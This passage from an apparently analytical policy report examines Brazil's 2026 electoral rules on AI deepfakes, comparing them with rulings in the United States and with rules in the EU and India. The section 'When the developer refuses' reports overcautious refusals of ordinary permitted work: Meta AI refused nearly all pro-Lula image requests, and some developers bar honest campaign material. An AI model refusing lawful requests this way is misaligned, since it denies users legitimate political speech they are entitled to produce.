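Nunes Marques did not discuss the shifted burden of proof when he presented the rules. The only official justification, given in article 9-I itself, is that manipulation can be too hard for a complainant to prove. This reason is sound in the hospital case, because the rival cannot prove that she never gave a speech, while the volunteer has the photograph, the voice sample and the script.

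Suppose instead that a nurse posts a real video of the candidate telling donors that she will close two hospitals, and the candidate says it's a deepfake. If the judge shifts the burden of proof, the nurse has to show that the information is true and explain how and at which stages she used AI, although she used none. She may be able to hand over her phone with the original file, but a neighbour who reposted the clip from a family group wouldn't have that file.

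Boselli and colleagues warned about this kind of impossible proof. Ordinary editing apps and many AI tools keep no record that an expert could audit. They wrote that detection software still has high error rates and is a weak basis for a judgment on its own. A campaign could exploit this by challenging authentic footage just to make its opponents spend time and money.

The judge's discretion would better protect lawful speech if the candidate first had to offer some sign of manipulation, such as a developer's watermark or an expert's report, and if the court accepted an original camera file as a sufficient answer. A sworn denial should not count as a sign of manipulation, because a politician caught on camera has a strong motive to give one.

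### Known cases

The evidence of wrongful removals in Brazil's recent elections is thin, and the most detailed complaint does not concern AI. In the 2026 consultation, federal deputy Erika Hilton, São Paulo councillor Amanda Paschoal, the activist Dário de Moura and another contributor told the Tribunal Superior Eleitoral that platforms had suppressed lawful campaigning on drug policy in every election from 2018 to 2024. They cited press reports about a candidate in Belo Horizonte in 2020, blocks on boosting in 2022 and account removals in August 2024. Meanwhile, they said, advertisements for cannabis investments circulated freely. Brazil's Supreme Court has protected advocacy of drug reform since 2011.

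This account comes from the complainants, and "systematic" censorship is hard to establish from a handful of cases. Still, it suggests that platforms' own rules can cause over-removal. A filter that enforces a platform's rules on drugs can catch a candidate's manifesto even when electoral law plays no part. The complainants asked for a right of defence, transparency about algorithms and liability for unjustified removal, but the court rejected their requests.

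In the best-documented mistake of 2026, Meta blocked the Lula campaign's advertising account. Meta corrected the mistake in about an hour, which few users could expect, but the campaign still had to go to court over the paid promotion it had lost.

Judges' own orders are harder to classify. The celebrity joke that cost Evandro Leitão R$15,000 and the AI football match that Lindbergh Farias posted were both political humour, and a critic of the rules may reasonably count them as lost speech. But the full TSE upheld both decisions, so legally neither was a wrongful removal or punishment.

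The share of contested removals that a platform or judge later reversed would give a better idea of the scale, but neither the TSE nor the large platforms appear to have published this rate for 2024 or 2026. A contributor to the consultation proposed storing removed posts in the TSE's repository of decisions and letting approved researchers study them, but the court rejected that too. Even a published rate could mislead, because if people appeal only against obvious mistakes, most appeals will succeed however accurate the other removals were.

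### How to get a post back

Since March 2026 the resolution has given some users whose posts disappear three rights. The platform must tell them why it removed the post and let them appeal, and they may ask a court to restore it. These rights appear in article 28, which deals with boosted content, and the first two apply to only four kinds of boosted post:

- false or technically unsupported claims that discredit the voting system
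- incitement of crimes against the democratic state
- posts that encourage the overthrow of the constitutional order
- political violence against women

The list does not include deepfakes or missing labels, so a comedian whose unpaid AI parody is removed has no right under these paragraphs to learn the reason. Boselli and colleagues called the new protections pioneering but very restricted. They are even more restricted than they appear, because ordinary people are not allowed to pay to boost campaign material. The paragraph on court restoration does not repeat the list, so a judge who read it broadly could apply it to any removed post, but the three organisations read it as part of the same narrow scheme.

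Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE) could have guarded against the removal of lawful political speech. *Contribuição Data Privacy Brasil Minuta Propaganda Eleitoral* (Bioni, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026), a submission from a digital rights organisation, asked the court to require reasons, immediate notice and a way to object whenever a platform or judge removed campaign material for breaking the labelling rules. The final article 9-B includes none of these safeguards.

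A poster who goes to court must prove that the post was lawful, after a private company has already decided that it was not. The paragraph also sets no deadline for a ruling. If Instagram removes a parody on the Friday before the vote, a judgment restoring it on Tuesday would vindicate the comedian but come too late to affect the election.

People who lose a whole account to a court order have stronger protection, because the judge must hear their defence. Bioni and colleagues had also wanted each order to explain why removing individual posts would not be enough. This would be sensible, because removing an account also removes everything lawful on it.

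### The American rulings

American judges have been much more hostile to rules like these. On 26 July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes satirical videos as "Mr Reagan", posted a video he labelled a parody, in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". California's governor, Gavin Newsom, denounced the video, and on 17 September he signed two laws on election deepfakes. *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), an account of the case by Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, says he sued within minutes.

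One of the laws, AB 2839, banned people from knowingly and maliciously distributing certain deceptive election content. According to Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*, the ban applied for 120 days before an election and, in some cases, 60 days after it. Spoto (2025), in *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*, noted that the law also allowed lawsuits against people who reposted such content and required labels on satire. Kohls's lawyers said the required label was too large to fit on his videos.

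In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck the law down on 29 August. He accepted that deepfakes threaten elections and that California had a compelling interest in regulating them, citing automated calls in 2024 that imitated Joe Biden's voice to tell New Hampshire voters not to vote. But the First Amendment gives political speech its strongest protection, and a state that restricts such speech because of its content must use the least restrictive means that would work.

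Mendez thought California had not done so. The law punished fakes that might harm a candidate but not flattering ones, which he considered viewpoint discrimination. It let candidates and broadcasters use labelled fakes on easier terms than other speakers. It required no proof of actual harm, unlike defamation or fraud law, and almost anyone who received the content could sue. He thought the mandatory label on satire would "kill the joke". He also found the law too vague, partly because California could not say whether Kohls's own video was illegal.

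Mendez suggested several narrower approaches. California could ban only false statements about when, where and how to vote, or only lies that actually intimidate or obstruct voters. It could allow only harmed candidates to sue. It could also rely on existing defamation law, public education and fact-checking. He cited evidence that X's user-written Community Notes and its Grok chatbot were already working at scale.

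The faith in Grok now looks misplaced, since its later answers to users identified the fake picture of Flávio Bolsonaro as real. Defamation law is also slow. The candidate in the hospital example might well win a defamation case, since the volunteer knew the speech was false, but only long after losing the election.

Brazil's rules would avoid a few of Mendez's objections. The deepfake ban covers fakes that help a candidate as well as those that harm one, and only parties, candidates and prosecutors can bring a propaganda complaint. The blackout window would be more open to his objection about satire than AB 2839 was, because it forbids even labelled parody, although it lasts about four days and the California ban began four months before the vote. The vagueness objection also applies to Brazil, where the TSE's own justices split 4–3 over whether to punish the AI video of Jair Bolsonaro.

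California's other law, AB 2655, is closer to article 9-E because it required large platforms to deal with deceptive content that users reported. Mendez struck it down the same month, but on different grounds. According to MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*, he held that it conflicted with Section 230, a federal law that shields platforms from liability for what users post.

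California appealed on 19 September 2025, and in January 2026 it asked the Ninth Circuit, the region's federal appeals court, to reinstate AB 2655. Kohls and other opponents answered on 11 March. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute summarises their brief as arguing, among other things, that the law leads platforms such as Rumble to censor too much. The court need not rule on this over-removal argument, because it could decide the whole case on Section 230. The briefs concern AB 2655, the platform law, and do not address the judgment against AB 2839.

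Other American courts have begun to rule similarly. In September 2026, Hansen reported in *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment* that Judge Susan Watters in Montana had ruled for a political action committee accused of breaking a new deepfake law. There are still no federal rules on AI in elections. In *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms*, Shapanka found no consensus among the states either, which left campaigns and AI developers to manage the risks under outdated laws written for other problems.

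### When the developer refuses

An AI developer can also block lawful political speech, and nobody else will see it. OpenAI and Midjourney prohibit some honest campaign material. Meta AI at one point refused nearly all requests for pro-Lula images, though any supporter could lawfully have drawn one by hand.

A refusal usually does less harm than a removal, because the user can try another tool or do the work without AI. But it is less likely to be corrected. The user may not learn which rule the filter applied, and has no removed post to show a judge. The resolution's rights to reasons and appeal also cover only published posts.

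Anthropic's April test suggests that its models rarely refuse legitimate election requests, but the company used its own policy to judge which requests were legitimate. Under its earlier ban on campaign material, a near-perfect score would have required refusing a great deal of lawful speech.

Brazilian law gives developers little additional reason to refuse ordinary campaign requests. During the consultation, a contributor proposed extending joint liability to services that generate illegal deepfakes, unless they could show they had acted diligently and in reasonable time. The Tribunal Superior Eleitoral rejected the proposal. Developers therefore face no specific penalty for fakes like the hospital video, but the decision also spared users many refusals. A developer knows even less than a platform about how someone will use a clip, so under the same liability it would have had to treat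 almost every realistic image of a politician as possibly illegal.

Developers could fix part of the problem themselves by naming the rule behind each refusal and letting a registered campaign ask a person to review the refusal.

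## Orders to foreign companies and conflicts between legal systems

Justice Bellizze could fine Meta R$7.5 million in the runoff case with a fair chance of collecting it, because Meta has a subsidiary, staff and advertising revenue in Brazil. Many AI developers have a much smaller presence there. If the volunteer had made the hospital video with a small foreign company's generator, the rival's lawyers might have won an order against that company and never received a reply.

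### What gives a Brazilian judge power over a foreign company

A judge dealing with a foreign company needs the legal authority to decide the case and a practical way to make the company obey. The authority is easy to establish in Brazil. The Civil Procedure Code lets courts hear disputes over acts that took place in the country, which covers a deepfake shown to Brazilian voters. The 2014 internet law also applies its rules on user data to foreign companies that offer a service to the Brazilian public, even if they have no office there.

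Whether a company complies depends more on its presence and assets in Brazil. A subsidiary or legal representative gives the court somewhere to send orders, and the internet law makes a local subsidiary share liability for fines imposed under it. In its June 2025 ruling on platform liability, the Supreme Court also required internet companies operating in Brazil to keep a representative there with full powers to answer lawsuits, carry out orders and pay fines. If a company still refuses to comply, a court can freeze its bank accounts or seize money that Brazilian customers owe it.

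As a last resort, courts can order Brazil's internet providers to block the service. Under article 57-I of the Elections Law, electoral courts can suspend access to a service's content for at most 24 hours, and each repeat offence doubles the period. The Supreme Court has ordered much longer blocks in criminal investigations.

| Service | Users in Brazil | Local company | Assets in Brazil | Blocking |
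|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | Give the court authority | Usually exists and can receive orders | Advertising revenue, bank accounts | Works for most users, but cuts off lawful posts too |
| Chatbot run from abroad | Give the court authority | May not exist | Subscription payments, if any | Works on a website or app, but not on a chatbot inside another service |
| Model behind an API | Use another company's product | The company selling the product may be Brazilian | Mostly belong to that company | Disables unrelated products and misses tools hosted abroad |
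| Downloaded weights | Run the model themselves | None needed | The user's own | Stops some new downloads, but not existing copies |

A chatbot company can serve millions of Brazilians without opening an office in Brazil. If it charges them, a court can try to seize the payments, but a free service leaves little to seize. A court can also order internet providers to block the website, and order Apple and Google, which both do business in Brazil, to remove the app from their stores. This doesn't work against Meta AI inside WhatsApp, because internet providers can't block the chatbot without also blocking people's messages.

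A developer is harder for a Brazilian court to reach when Brazilians use its model only through an API. Suppose a São Paulo start-up sells campaigns a video tool that sends every request to a model in California. The court has full power over the start-up and can order it to close the tool. It could also order the developer to cut off the start-up's account, which is a narrow and practical remedy if the developer cooperates. Blocking the API throughout Brazil would be a poor substitute because it would disable the software of any bank or clinic that relied on the same model, while the start-up could keep operating by renting a server in another country.

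When a model's weights can be downloaded, the court has almost no company to give orders to. It can order a website to remove the files, but even a developer with a large Brazilian subsidiary can't recall the copies people already have. The court then has to pursue the campaign or its supplier.

### X Brasil's claim that it controls neither X nor Grok

X Brasil, the São Paulo company that filed the plan for X and Grok, told the TSE that it has no technical or legal means to intervene in how either service works. Brazilian users contract with X Corp., an American company, and SpaceXAI runs Grok. X Brasil says it is independent of both companies.

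The technical half of this claim is easy to believe, since a legal team in São Paulo probably can't delete a post from X's servers or change Grok's filters. The legal half is harder to reconcile with what X Brasil does. It receives court orders at a dedicated email address, checks that they are authentic, and works out what they cover, where they apply and when they must be carried out. If an order is unclear, its lawyers raise the problem with the court. X Brasil then passes the order to the teams that can carry it out, and they tell the lawyers in Brazil when they have finished so that the lawyers can prove compliance. X Brasil also wrote that it cooperates with X's operators and SpaceXAI throughout.

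X Brasil's account also leaves unclear who filed the plan. The TSE's ordinance requires the application provider to file it, and X Brasil stated in a footnote that X's operators are the application providers under Brazil's internet law. Either X Brasil filed on the operators' behalf, which means it had some legal way to commit them, or the companies required to file a plan have not filed one.

A judge would probably choose the first reading, because X Brasil ended the plan by calling it a commitment by all three companies. But SpaceXAI could argue that it never signed the promises about Grok. The court's president could settle this easily by asking X Corp. and SpaceXAI to confirm in writing that the plan binds them.

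There is a fair argument for X Brasil's position. A local company has good reason to put the limits of its control on record before anyone threatens its employees, because courts that can't reach a foreign company sometimes punish people they can reach. In March 2016 Brazilian police arrested Diego Dzodan, a Facebook vice-president in São Paulo, because WhatsApp had not handed over messages in a drug case. Facebook owned WhatsApp, but Dzodan didn't run it, and WhatsApp said it did not have the messages. A higher-court judge released him the next day.

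This argument is much weaker against fining the group, whose companies can decide among themselves who pays, than against jailing employees. The Supreme Court's 2025 requirement would also achieve little if a representative could accept every order and then say it had no power to carry any out.

### OpenAI's filing from San Francisco

OpenAI OpCo, LLC, OpenAI's American operating company, filed in its own name, so the TSE can hold that company to what it wrote about ChatGPT without first working out which affiliate controls the service. But the filing's only address is in San Francisco, where a Brazilian judge can't send a bailiff or freeze an account.

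The electoral courts need an account on Kodex, a commercial portal for government requests, to send OpenAI an order, and OpenAI offered to help them set one up. It promised to answer within the court's deadline if the order is valid, identifies the account or content clearly enough, and concerns something OpenAI controls. These conditions are ordinary, but OpenAI is the first to judge whether an order meets them, and a court that disagreed would have to pursue the order by other means.

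OpenAI's arrangement makes it easier to find out who promised what, while X Brasil's makes it easier to collect a fine. The TSE could have both advantages if it required the foreign operator to sign the plan and the Brazilian representative to accept orders and penalties under it. The ordinance does not require this.

### When another country's law forbids an answer

The ordinance has a fairly narrow exception for information that another country's law forbids a company to disclose. To use it, the company must identify the information, the part of the ordinance that requires it, and the foreign statute or rule that forbids its disclosure, rather than citing American law in general.

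The TSE also guards against overuse of the exception. The court's president must consider a company's refusals together as well as individually, and reject them if they would leave the court unable to supervise the company. Without these limits, a foreign government could protect its companies by passing a law that forbids them to answer Brazilian regulators.

The clause covers only information for compliance plans. It doesn't excuse a company from obeying a judge's order for records related to a particular video, and such orders are more likely to cause a conflict.

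In the hospital case, the most useful record is the prompt in which the volunteer typed the false announcement. The Stored Communications Act, a 1986 American law, generally bars companies from giving foreign governments the contents of users' communications. Investigators usually have to request them through a legal assistance treaty, which can take months. As of 2025, the United States had exempted Britain and Australia through data agreements, but not Brazil. Brazil's Supreme Court, however, held in February 2023 that Brazilian authorities may demand data directly from foreign technology companies without going through the treaty.

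A developer could therefore receive a Brazilian order to hand over a prompt that American law may forbid it to release. American courts have not settled how far the 1986 law protects conversations with a chatbot, since Congress wrote it with messages between people in mind. The law is less strict about account details, so the developer could probably tell the judge who the customer was and when the request arrived. Those details might identify the volunteer, but a campaign could still say that the volunteer had asked for something harmless and somebody else had altered the clip.

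### The suspension of X in 2024

The main test of the strongest sanction came in 2024, in a dispute unrelated to AI. Alexandre de Moraes, acting as a Supreme Court justice, had ordered X to block accounts in criminal investigations into disinformation and attacks on Brazil's institutions. X refused to obey several of the orders, and its owner, Elon Musk, called them censorship. On 17 August X announced it was closing its Brazilian office, saying Moraes had threatened to arrest its legal representative.

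This left Moraes with no one in Brazil to receive his orders. He gave X 24 hours to name a new representative, and when it didn't, he ordered the whole service blocked on 30 August. A panel of five justices, including Moraes, unanimously upheld the decision three days later.

Moraes also froze the Brazilian bank accounts of Starlink, a satellite internet company with customers in Brazil, to secure X's fines. Starlink belonged to SpaceX, which Musk also controlled, and Moraes treated the companies as one economic group. The freeze was harsh, because SpaceX had shareholders who owned no part of X, but it was effective. In September he had about R$18 million transferred from X's and Starlink's accounts and lifted the freeze. If a court took the same view of SpaceXAI, it could use Starlink's Brazilian revenue to enforce orders about Grok.

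X gave in during September. It blocked the accounts, appointed a representative and paid the remaining fines, which brought the total to about R$28.6 million. Moraes lifted the suspension on 8 October, after 39 days.

In the meantime, X's Brazilian users, estimated at about 20 million to 40 million people, had lost the service, though most had not been accused of any wrongdoing. Moraes threatened a fine of R$50,000 a day for anyone who got around the block with a virtual private network (VPN), software that makes a user appear to be in another country. One day's fine was more than a year's pay for many Brazilians, and the national bar association asked the court to reconsider it. Moraes had also ordered Apple and Google to remove VPN apps from their stores, but he withdrew that part of the order the same day.

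The block was in force during the first round of the municipal elections on 6 October. Candidates couldn't reach voters on X that weekend, and voters couldn't use it to check a rumour or criticise a mayor. X came back before the runoffs on 27 October.

The suspension shows that blocking can work against a company that wants the Brazilian market and has money there. It is less clear that a court could use it against a bigger service. X Brasil gave the TSE figures from a 2025 survey in which about 16 percent of Brazilian internet users aged 16 or over used X daily, against 91 percent for WhatsApp. Brazilian judges blocked WhatsApp several times in 2015 and 2016, but higher courts reversed the orders within about a day because the disruption was so large. The more Brazilians depend on a service, the harder it is for a court to carry out a threat to block it, and companies can anticipate this.

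Rumble, an American video platform, had less at stake in Brazil. Moraes blocked it in February 2025 after it failed to name a representative there. By then Rumble had taken the dispute to an American court.

### Visas, sanctions and tariffs

The American government responded to Brazil's judges on 18 July 2025, when Secretary of State Marco Rubio revoked the visas of Moraes, his "allies" on the Supreme Court and their close relatives. Rubio did not publish a full list. According to press reports, those who lost visas included Toffoli and Cármen Lúcia, who was then president of the TSE and had drafted its 2024 AI rules. Nunes Marques and Mendonça reportedly kept theirs.

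Revoking judges' visas according to how they vote is a bad way to object to Moraes's orders, whatever their merits, because it gives the next judge a personal reason to consider Washington's reaction when deciding a case. Losing a visa does a judge little harm, but the US government soon went further.

On 30 July 2025 the Treasury Department sanctioned Moraes under the Global Magnitsky programme, freezing any American assets he held and barring Americans from doing business with him. It accused him of arbitrary detentions and of suppressing free expression. In September it sanctioned his wife too, and the State Department revoked more visas, including that of Benedito Gonçalves, a former TSE justice. The Treasury lifted the sanctions on the couple on 12 December 2025, but this did not in itself restore anyone's visa.

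The trade dispute lasted longer. In July 2025 President Donald Trump announced 50 percent tariffs on Brazilian goods, citing the prosecution of Jair Bolsonaro and Brazilian court orders to American social networks. The U.S. Supreme Court struck the tariffs down in February 2026 because the administration had no authority to impose them under emergency powers, according to Xinhua's *U.S. unveils 25 pct tariffs on certain goods from Brazil* (2026).

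By then the Office of the U.S. Trade Representative was investigating Brazil under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which provides a firmer legal basis for tariffs. When the office opened the case in July 2025, it suggested that Brazil might be retaliating against American companies for failing to censor political speech. A year later it found several Brazilian practices unreasonable and discriminatory. On 15 July 2026 the United States announced 25 percent tariffs on certain Brazilian goods, starting on 22 July, with exemptions for coffee, beef and some orange products.

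Xinhua lists intellectual property and environmental rules alongside digital trade as reasons for these tariffs, so changing how Brazil's courts treat platforms would not necessarily end the tariffs. Brazil's government still saw the investigation as political. Sputnik Brasil, a Russian state outlet, reports in *Itamaraty critica investigação e tarifaço dos EUA* (2026) that the foreign ministry called it an attempt to interfere in the Brazilian justice system.

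The TSE added obligations for American companies despite the pressure. Nunes Marques signed Ordinance 463 on 27 July, five days after the date set for the tariffs. The court might have chosen heavier penalties without the pressure, but no public evidence shows this. Brazilian exporters, who have no say in the court's decisions, bear most of the cost of the tariffs.

### The lawsuit in Florida

Rumble and Trump Media, the company behind Truth Social, sued Moraes in a federal court in Florida in February 2025. Trump Media joined because Truth Social relies on Rumble's technology. Menon (2026) reports in *Justiça dos EUA nega julgamento à revelia de Moraes e autoriza AGU* that the companies argue Moraes's orders to block accounts breach the First Amendment and have no force in the United States.

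Judge Mary Scriven refused the companies an emergency order that same month because there was nothing to block. Moraes had not sent his orders through the treaty channels that would give them effect in the United States, and nobody was trying to enforce them there. The companies therefore didn't have to obey the orders in the United States.

On 23 June 2026 the court refused to rule against Moraes by default, let Brazil join the case to defend him, and put off deciding whether to dismiss the suit, according to Law360's *Judge Allows Brazil To Join Trump Suit Against Justice*. In July it gave the companies another week to respond (Galão, 2026, *Juíza nega pedido do Brasil e dá mais prazo no caso Moraes*), and they opposed dismissal, according to *Trump Media and Rumble Refuse to Drop Their US Lawsuit Against Brazil's Justice Moraes* (Lopez, 2026).

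Brazil's attorney general's office announced its latest filing on 12 August, with the case still undecided. It argued that American law itself makes foreign states immune from such suits, and added that five Brazilian Supreme Court justices had endorsed Moraes's decisions (Richter, 2026, *AGU defende arquivamento de processo contra Moraes nos EUA*). The endorsements support the immunity argument because they make the orders look like acts of the Brazilian state rather than one man's campaign against Rumble.

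The outcome matters less than the publicity suggests. If the companies win, an American judge will declare that the orders can't be enforced in the United States, which is more or less what Scriven said in 2025. That ruling couldn't make a Brazilian internet provider carry Rumble. If Brazil wins on immunity, Moraes's orders still won't bind anyone in Florida. A victory for the companies could matter more to AI developers with no presence in Brazil, which could cite it when ignoring an order from the TSE.

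### Removing a post in Brazil or everywhere

Much of this conflict is over where a removal order applies. A platform can hide a post from users who appear to be in Brazil or delete it for everyone. X can remove content everywhere if it breaks X's own terms. X Brasil told the TSE that when content breaks only Brazilian law, X can restrict it in Brazil in response to a valid request. The hospital video probably breaks X's ban on deceptive synthetic media, so X could remove it worldwide. A labelled cartoon posted during the blackout window breaks only the Brazilian rule, so people in Portugal could still watch it.

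X Brasil also listed excessive or politically motivated government requests among its twelve risks to the election, and scored the risk as low. The document was addressed to a court that sends such requests. Listing the risk was reasonable because a court can harm an election by ordering the wrong posts removed, although a company has an obvious interest in saying so.

Users can get around blocks that apply in only one country. In July 2020, when Moraes ordered Facebook and Twitter to block accounts belonging to supporters of Jair Bolsonaro, the companies first hid them only in Brazil. Some users changed their location settings and kept reading the accounts. Moraes then demanded a worldwide block. Facebook complied after he fined it and a Brazilian employee faced possible criminal liability, but it objected that he was restricting speech outside his jurisdiction.

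Courts elsewhere have disagreed about whether one country can order content removed worldwide. In 2017 Canada's Supreme Court upheld an order requiring Google to remove a company's websites from its search results worldwide, and a federal judge in California then ruled that the order was unenforceable in the United States. The European Union's highest court held in 2019 that EU law does not prevent national courts from ordering the worldwide removal of defamatory posts. But in May 2024 an Australian judge declined to extend an order requiring X to hide a video of a stabbing in a Sydney church from all users worldwide. X had already blocked the video in Australia, and the judge did not think it reasonable for an Australian regulator to decide what the rest of the world could see.

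Brazil has a strong claim to decide which campaign material may circulate among its voters. It holds the election, its citizens live with the result, and a foreign company that earns money from them shouldn't choose which Brazilian laws to follow. If American free-speech law governed every American platform abroad, Brazil could hardly enforce its election rules online, because most of the large platforms are American.

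That claim is less persuasive when the order also applies to people who can't vote in Brazil. If Brazil can have a post removed for readers in Lisbon, a government that jails its critics may ask for the same power, and companies would find it hard to explain why they obey one court and not another. People everywhere could end up with only the speech that the strictest country allows.

For most campaign videos, blocking access only in Brazil is enough. Brazilians who live abroad can vote only for president, so a fake about a candidate for governor can't affect any votes cast abroad. A fake about a presidential candidate is harder to deal with, because hundreds of thousands of Brazilians vote from abroad and could still see it. Even in that case, a court could ask the platform to attach a correction worldwide and remove the video only in Brazil.

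Voters can use VPNs to get around location-based blocks, but this is a minor weakness in most campaigns. Few voters will change their apparent location to see a particular fake, and those who do have usually heard that a court banned it.

The same choice arises with AI tools, but it is easier to miss. For the blackout window, the TSE required companies to explain how they would stop differences in location or system clocks from creating unintended exceptions. X Brasil promised limits on what Grok publishes "in the country". Such a restriction does not affect users elsewhere if the company can tell where they are. If a developer instead retrained its model to satisfy Brazil's ban on ranking candidates, the model might also stop comparing candidates for voters in Canada, even though no Brazilian judge had asked for that.

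## How the European Union, India and South Korea divide the duties

A company that sells the same video generator in Brazil, the European Union (EU), India and South Korea deals with a different kind of authority in each place. In Brazil, an electoral court writes the rules on synthetic campaign content and judges the cases. The EU relies on general laws about AI and platforms, while India relies mostly on rules from a government ministry. Under a law passed by South Korea's parliament, realistic campaign fakes are a crime during the last three months before a vote.

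### The European Union

The main EU rule is article 50 of the AI Act, which the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopted in 2024. It applies to commercial advertisements as well as campaign speeches. It places duties on providers (the companies that put an AI system on the market) and deployers (the people or organisations that use it).

Providers must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a form that software can detect. This duty covers open-source systems, although anyone who downloads one can try to remove the code that adds the mark. Tools that only help with standard editing are exempt.

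Deployers who publish a deepfake must disclose that AI made or altered it by the time somebody first sees or hears it. For obvious satire, a notice that doesn't spoil the work is enough. A comedian could therefore publish a realistic duet between two presidential candidates with a small notice, but Brazil's deepfake ban might forbid it. AI-written text on matters of public interest also needs a notice, unless a person reviews it and somebody takes editorial responsibility.

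A late amendment, known as the AI Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the Act's rules on high-risk systems to December 2027, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). The law firm Ropes & Gray describes article 50 as largely untouched, and the disclosure duty for deployers began on 2 August as planned. The exception was the duty to mark synthetic output. According to Compliance Hub, a guide for businesses, systems already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to comply, while newer ones had to mark their output from the first day. A video generator on sale since the spring could therefore lawfully produce unmarked campaign videos in Europe all autumn.

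Breaking article 50 can cost a company up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. National market surveillance authorities, which also check products for safety, do most of the enforcement, while the European Commission and its AI Office supervise general-purpose models. None of these bodies runs elections. The enforcement powers of the Commission and the AI Office grew on 2 August, according to Massa, Grech and Scicluna.

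If the volunteer had made the hospital video in an EU country, the generator's provider would have had to mark the file even if it was a small firm, whereas in Brazil a small firm that adds no mark breaks no rule. Under the EU's Act, the campaign would have had to disclose the fake, but the volunteer might not have, because the Act does not count someone who uses AI for a personal, non-professional activity as a deployer. It is debatable whether unpaid campaigning fits that description, and a party that wanted to avoid the duty would have a reason to let its supporters post the video instead.

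The AI Act doesn't ban the video, however false it is. Whether it is banned depends on national law. In France, for instance, a judge can order measures within 48 hours against false claims spread deliberately and on a massive scale in the three months before a national vote.

The Digital Services Act, a separate EU law from 2022, sets out the platforms' duties. Services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess each year how they might harm elections, among other risks, and take reasonable measures to reduce those risks. The law lists prominent marking of deepfakes as one possible measure. In 2024 the Commission published election guidelines that recommend dedicated teams for each vote, clear labels on AI content and contact with national authorities. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover.

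The EU's approach resembles Brazil's compliance plans, except that the EU requires an independent audit every year and can fine a company for a weak risk assessment as well as a missing one. It is much less useful to a candidate who needs a post removed urgently, because the law sets no fixed deadline for removal and a platform risks liability for keeping a video only if the video is illegal under some other law.

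National electoral bodies can alert platforms and join the meetings the guidelines encourage, but they don't write these rules or impose the fines. In October 2025, days before Ireland's presidential election, a fake news bulletin on Facebook showed Catherine Connolly, the candidate who went on to win, withdrawing from the race. Meta took it down after roughly six hours, much faster than the 49 hours in the Brazilian example, but EU law did not guarantee such a quick removal.

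The Commission has used its powers slowly. It opened a case against TikTok in December 2024, after Romania's constitutional court annulled a presidential election. The case concerned recommendations, coordinated accounts and political advertising rather than deepfakes. A year later the Commission fined X €120 million, also for problems other than deepfakes: its paid blue ticks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data.

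It is too early to say much about article 50. In late August, weeks after the disclosure duty began, Rijsbosch and colleagues found platform labels on only a third of the deepfakes they identified. That is a poor result for the platforms, but it doesn't measure compliance with the Act, because article 50 puts the duty on whoever publishes the fake.

### India

The Election Commission of India hosted an international forum on deepfakes in July 2026, which Brazil's Superior Electoral Court attended to exchange good practice, according to Tribunal Superior Eleitoral's *TSE debate impacto da IA e combate a deepfakes* (2026). But the Commission's own instructions on AI are advisories to political parties, based on its general constitutional power to supervise elections.

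In May 2024, during the national election, India's Election Commission told parties to remove deepfakes from their accounts within three hours of learning about them. In January 2025 it asked them to label AI material. That October, before the state election in Bihar, it required labels to cover at least a tenth of the visible picture, or the first tenth of an audio clip. It also required parties to name whoever was responsible for the material and to keep a record of every AI item, including who made it and when.

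Brazil could benefit from copying India's record-keeping requirement. A Brazilian judge can make a campaign explain how it produced a disputed video, but the campaign may have kept no records, or may falsely claim that it kept none. A party required to keep a file on each item can't easily use that excuse. However, India's advisories carry no fine of their own. The Election Commission can reprimand a party or stop a politician from campaigning for a few days, but supporters with no formal role can ignore it.

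India's binding rules for companies come from the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, which amended its IT Rules on 10 February 2026 to cover synthetic content, according to Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content*. The legal news site Bar and Bench (2026) reported that the changes would take effect on 20 February and that the ministry made them using its rule-making powers under a law from 2000. Parliament did not vote on a new deepfake law.

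The rules apply to "intermediaries", a category of internet services in which the ministry now includes AI tools as well as platforms. A service that lets people make synthetic content must label it prominently and, where technically feasible, embed permanent metadata that identifies the service. According to the legal publisher Chambers, the service also may not let users remove the label or the metadata.

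The service must also use technical measures to stop people from making unlawful fakes, including ones that deceptively show a real person saying something they never said. The hospital video fits this description almost exactly. Neither Brazil's article 28 nor article 50 of the AI Act requires a developer to refuse a request to make it.

In India, large social networks have to ask users whether a post is synthetic, check the answer by technical means and label the post if it is. Unlike platforms in Brazil, they can't defend themselves by saying they never checked.

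The ministry also cut the time for removal after an official notice to three hours, down from 36, according to Outlook Business' *Social Media Platforms Get 3 Hours to Remove Unlawful, AI Content* (2026). The shorter deadlines cover all unlawful content, not only AI content, according to LexisNexis' *What has government laid down on AI labelling?* (2026). For complaints from people impersonated in a post, the limit fell from 24 hours to two.

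In the earlier example, the volunteer posted the video at 6 p.m. on a Tuesday, and the rival's lawyers went to a Brazilian judge at noon the next day. In India, the rival could have complained directly to the platform without needing a judge. If she had done so at noon, the video should have been gone by 2 p.m., after 20 hours online instead of 49.

Two hours isn't long enough to find out whether a convincing video is real, so a politician caught on camera can call the recording a deepfake and hope that a nervous moderator deletes it. The three-hour orders can come from "authorities or courts", according to Convergence Now's *India Curbs “AI Content” Takedown Time to Three Hours* (2026), and the authorities include senior officials and police officers. A party in government therefore has influence over people who can order its opponents' posts removed without a judge's approval. Brazil's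 system has many flaws, but it doesn't give a governing party this influence.

The main sanction for a company is the loss of its safe harbour, the legal protection from liability for what users post. Losing it would seriously harm a social network. An AI developer may have less to lose, because it is unsettled whether a video generated by its own model counts as a user's content, and if it doesn't, the developer never had the protection.

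There appears to be no official count of election deepfakes in India, so the results are hard to judge. The older route was slow in at least one case. In September 2025 the Bihar branch of the opposition Congress party posted an AI video in which Prime Minister Narendra Modi's late mother scolded him in a dream, and the Patna High Court ordered its removal about a week later. Under the 2026 rules an official could have demanded its removal within three hours, and the official would have decided, at least at first, whether the political sketch was unlawful.

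### South Korea

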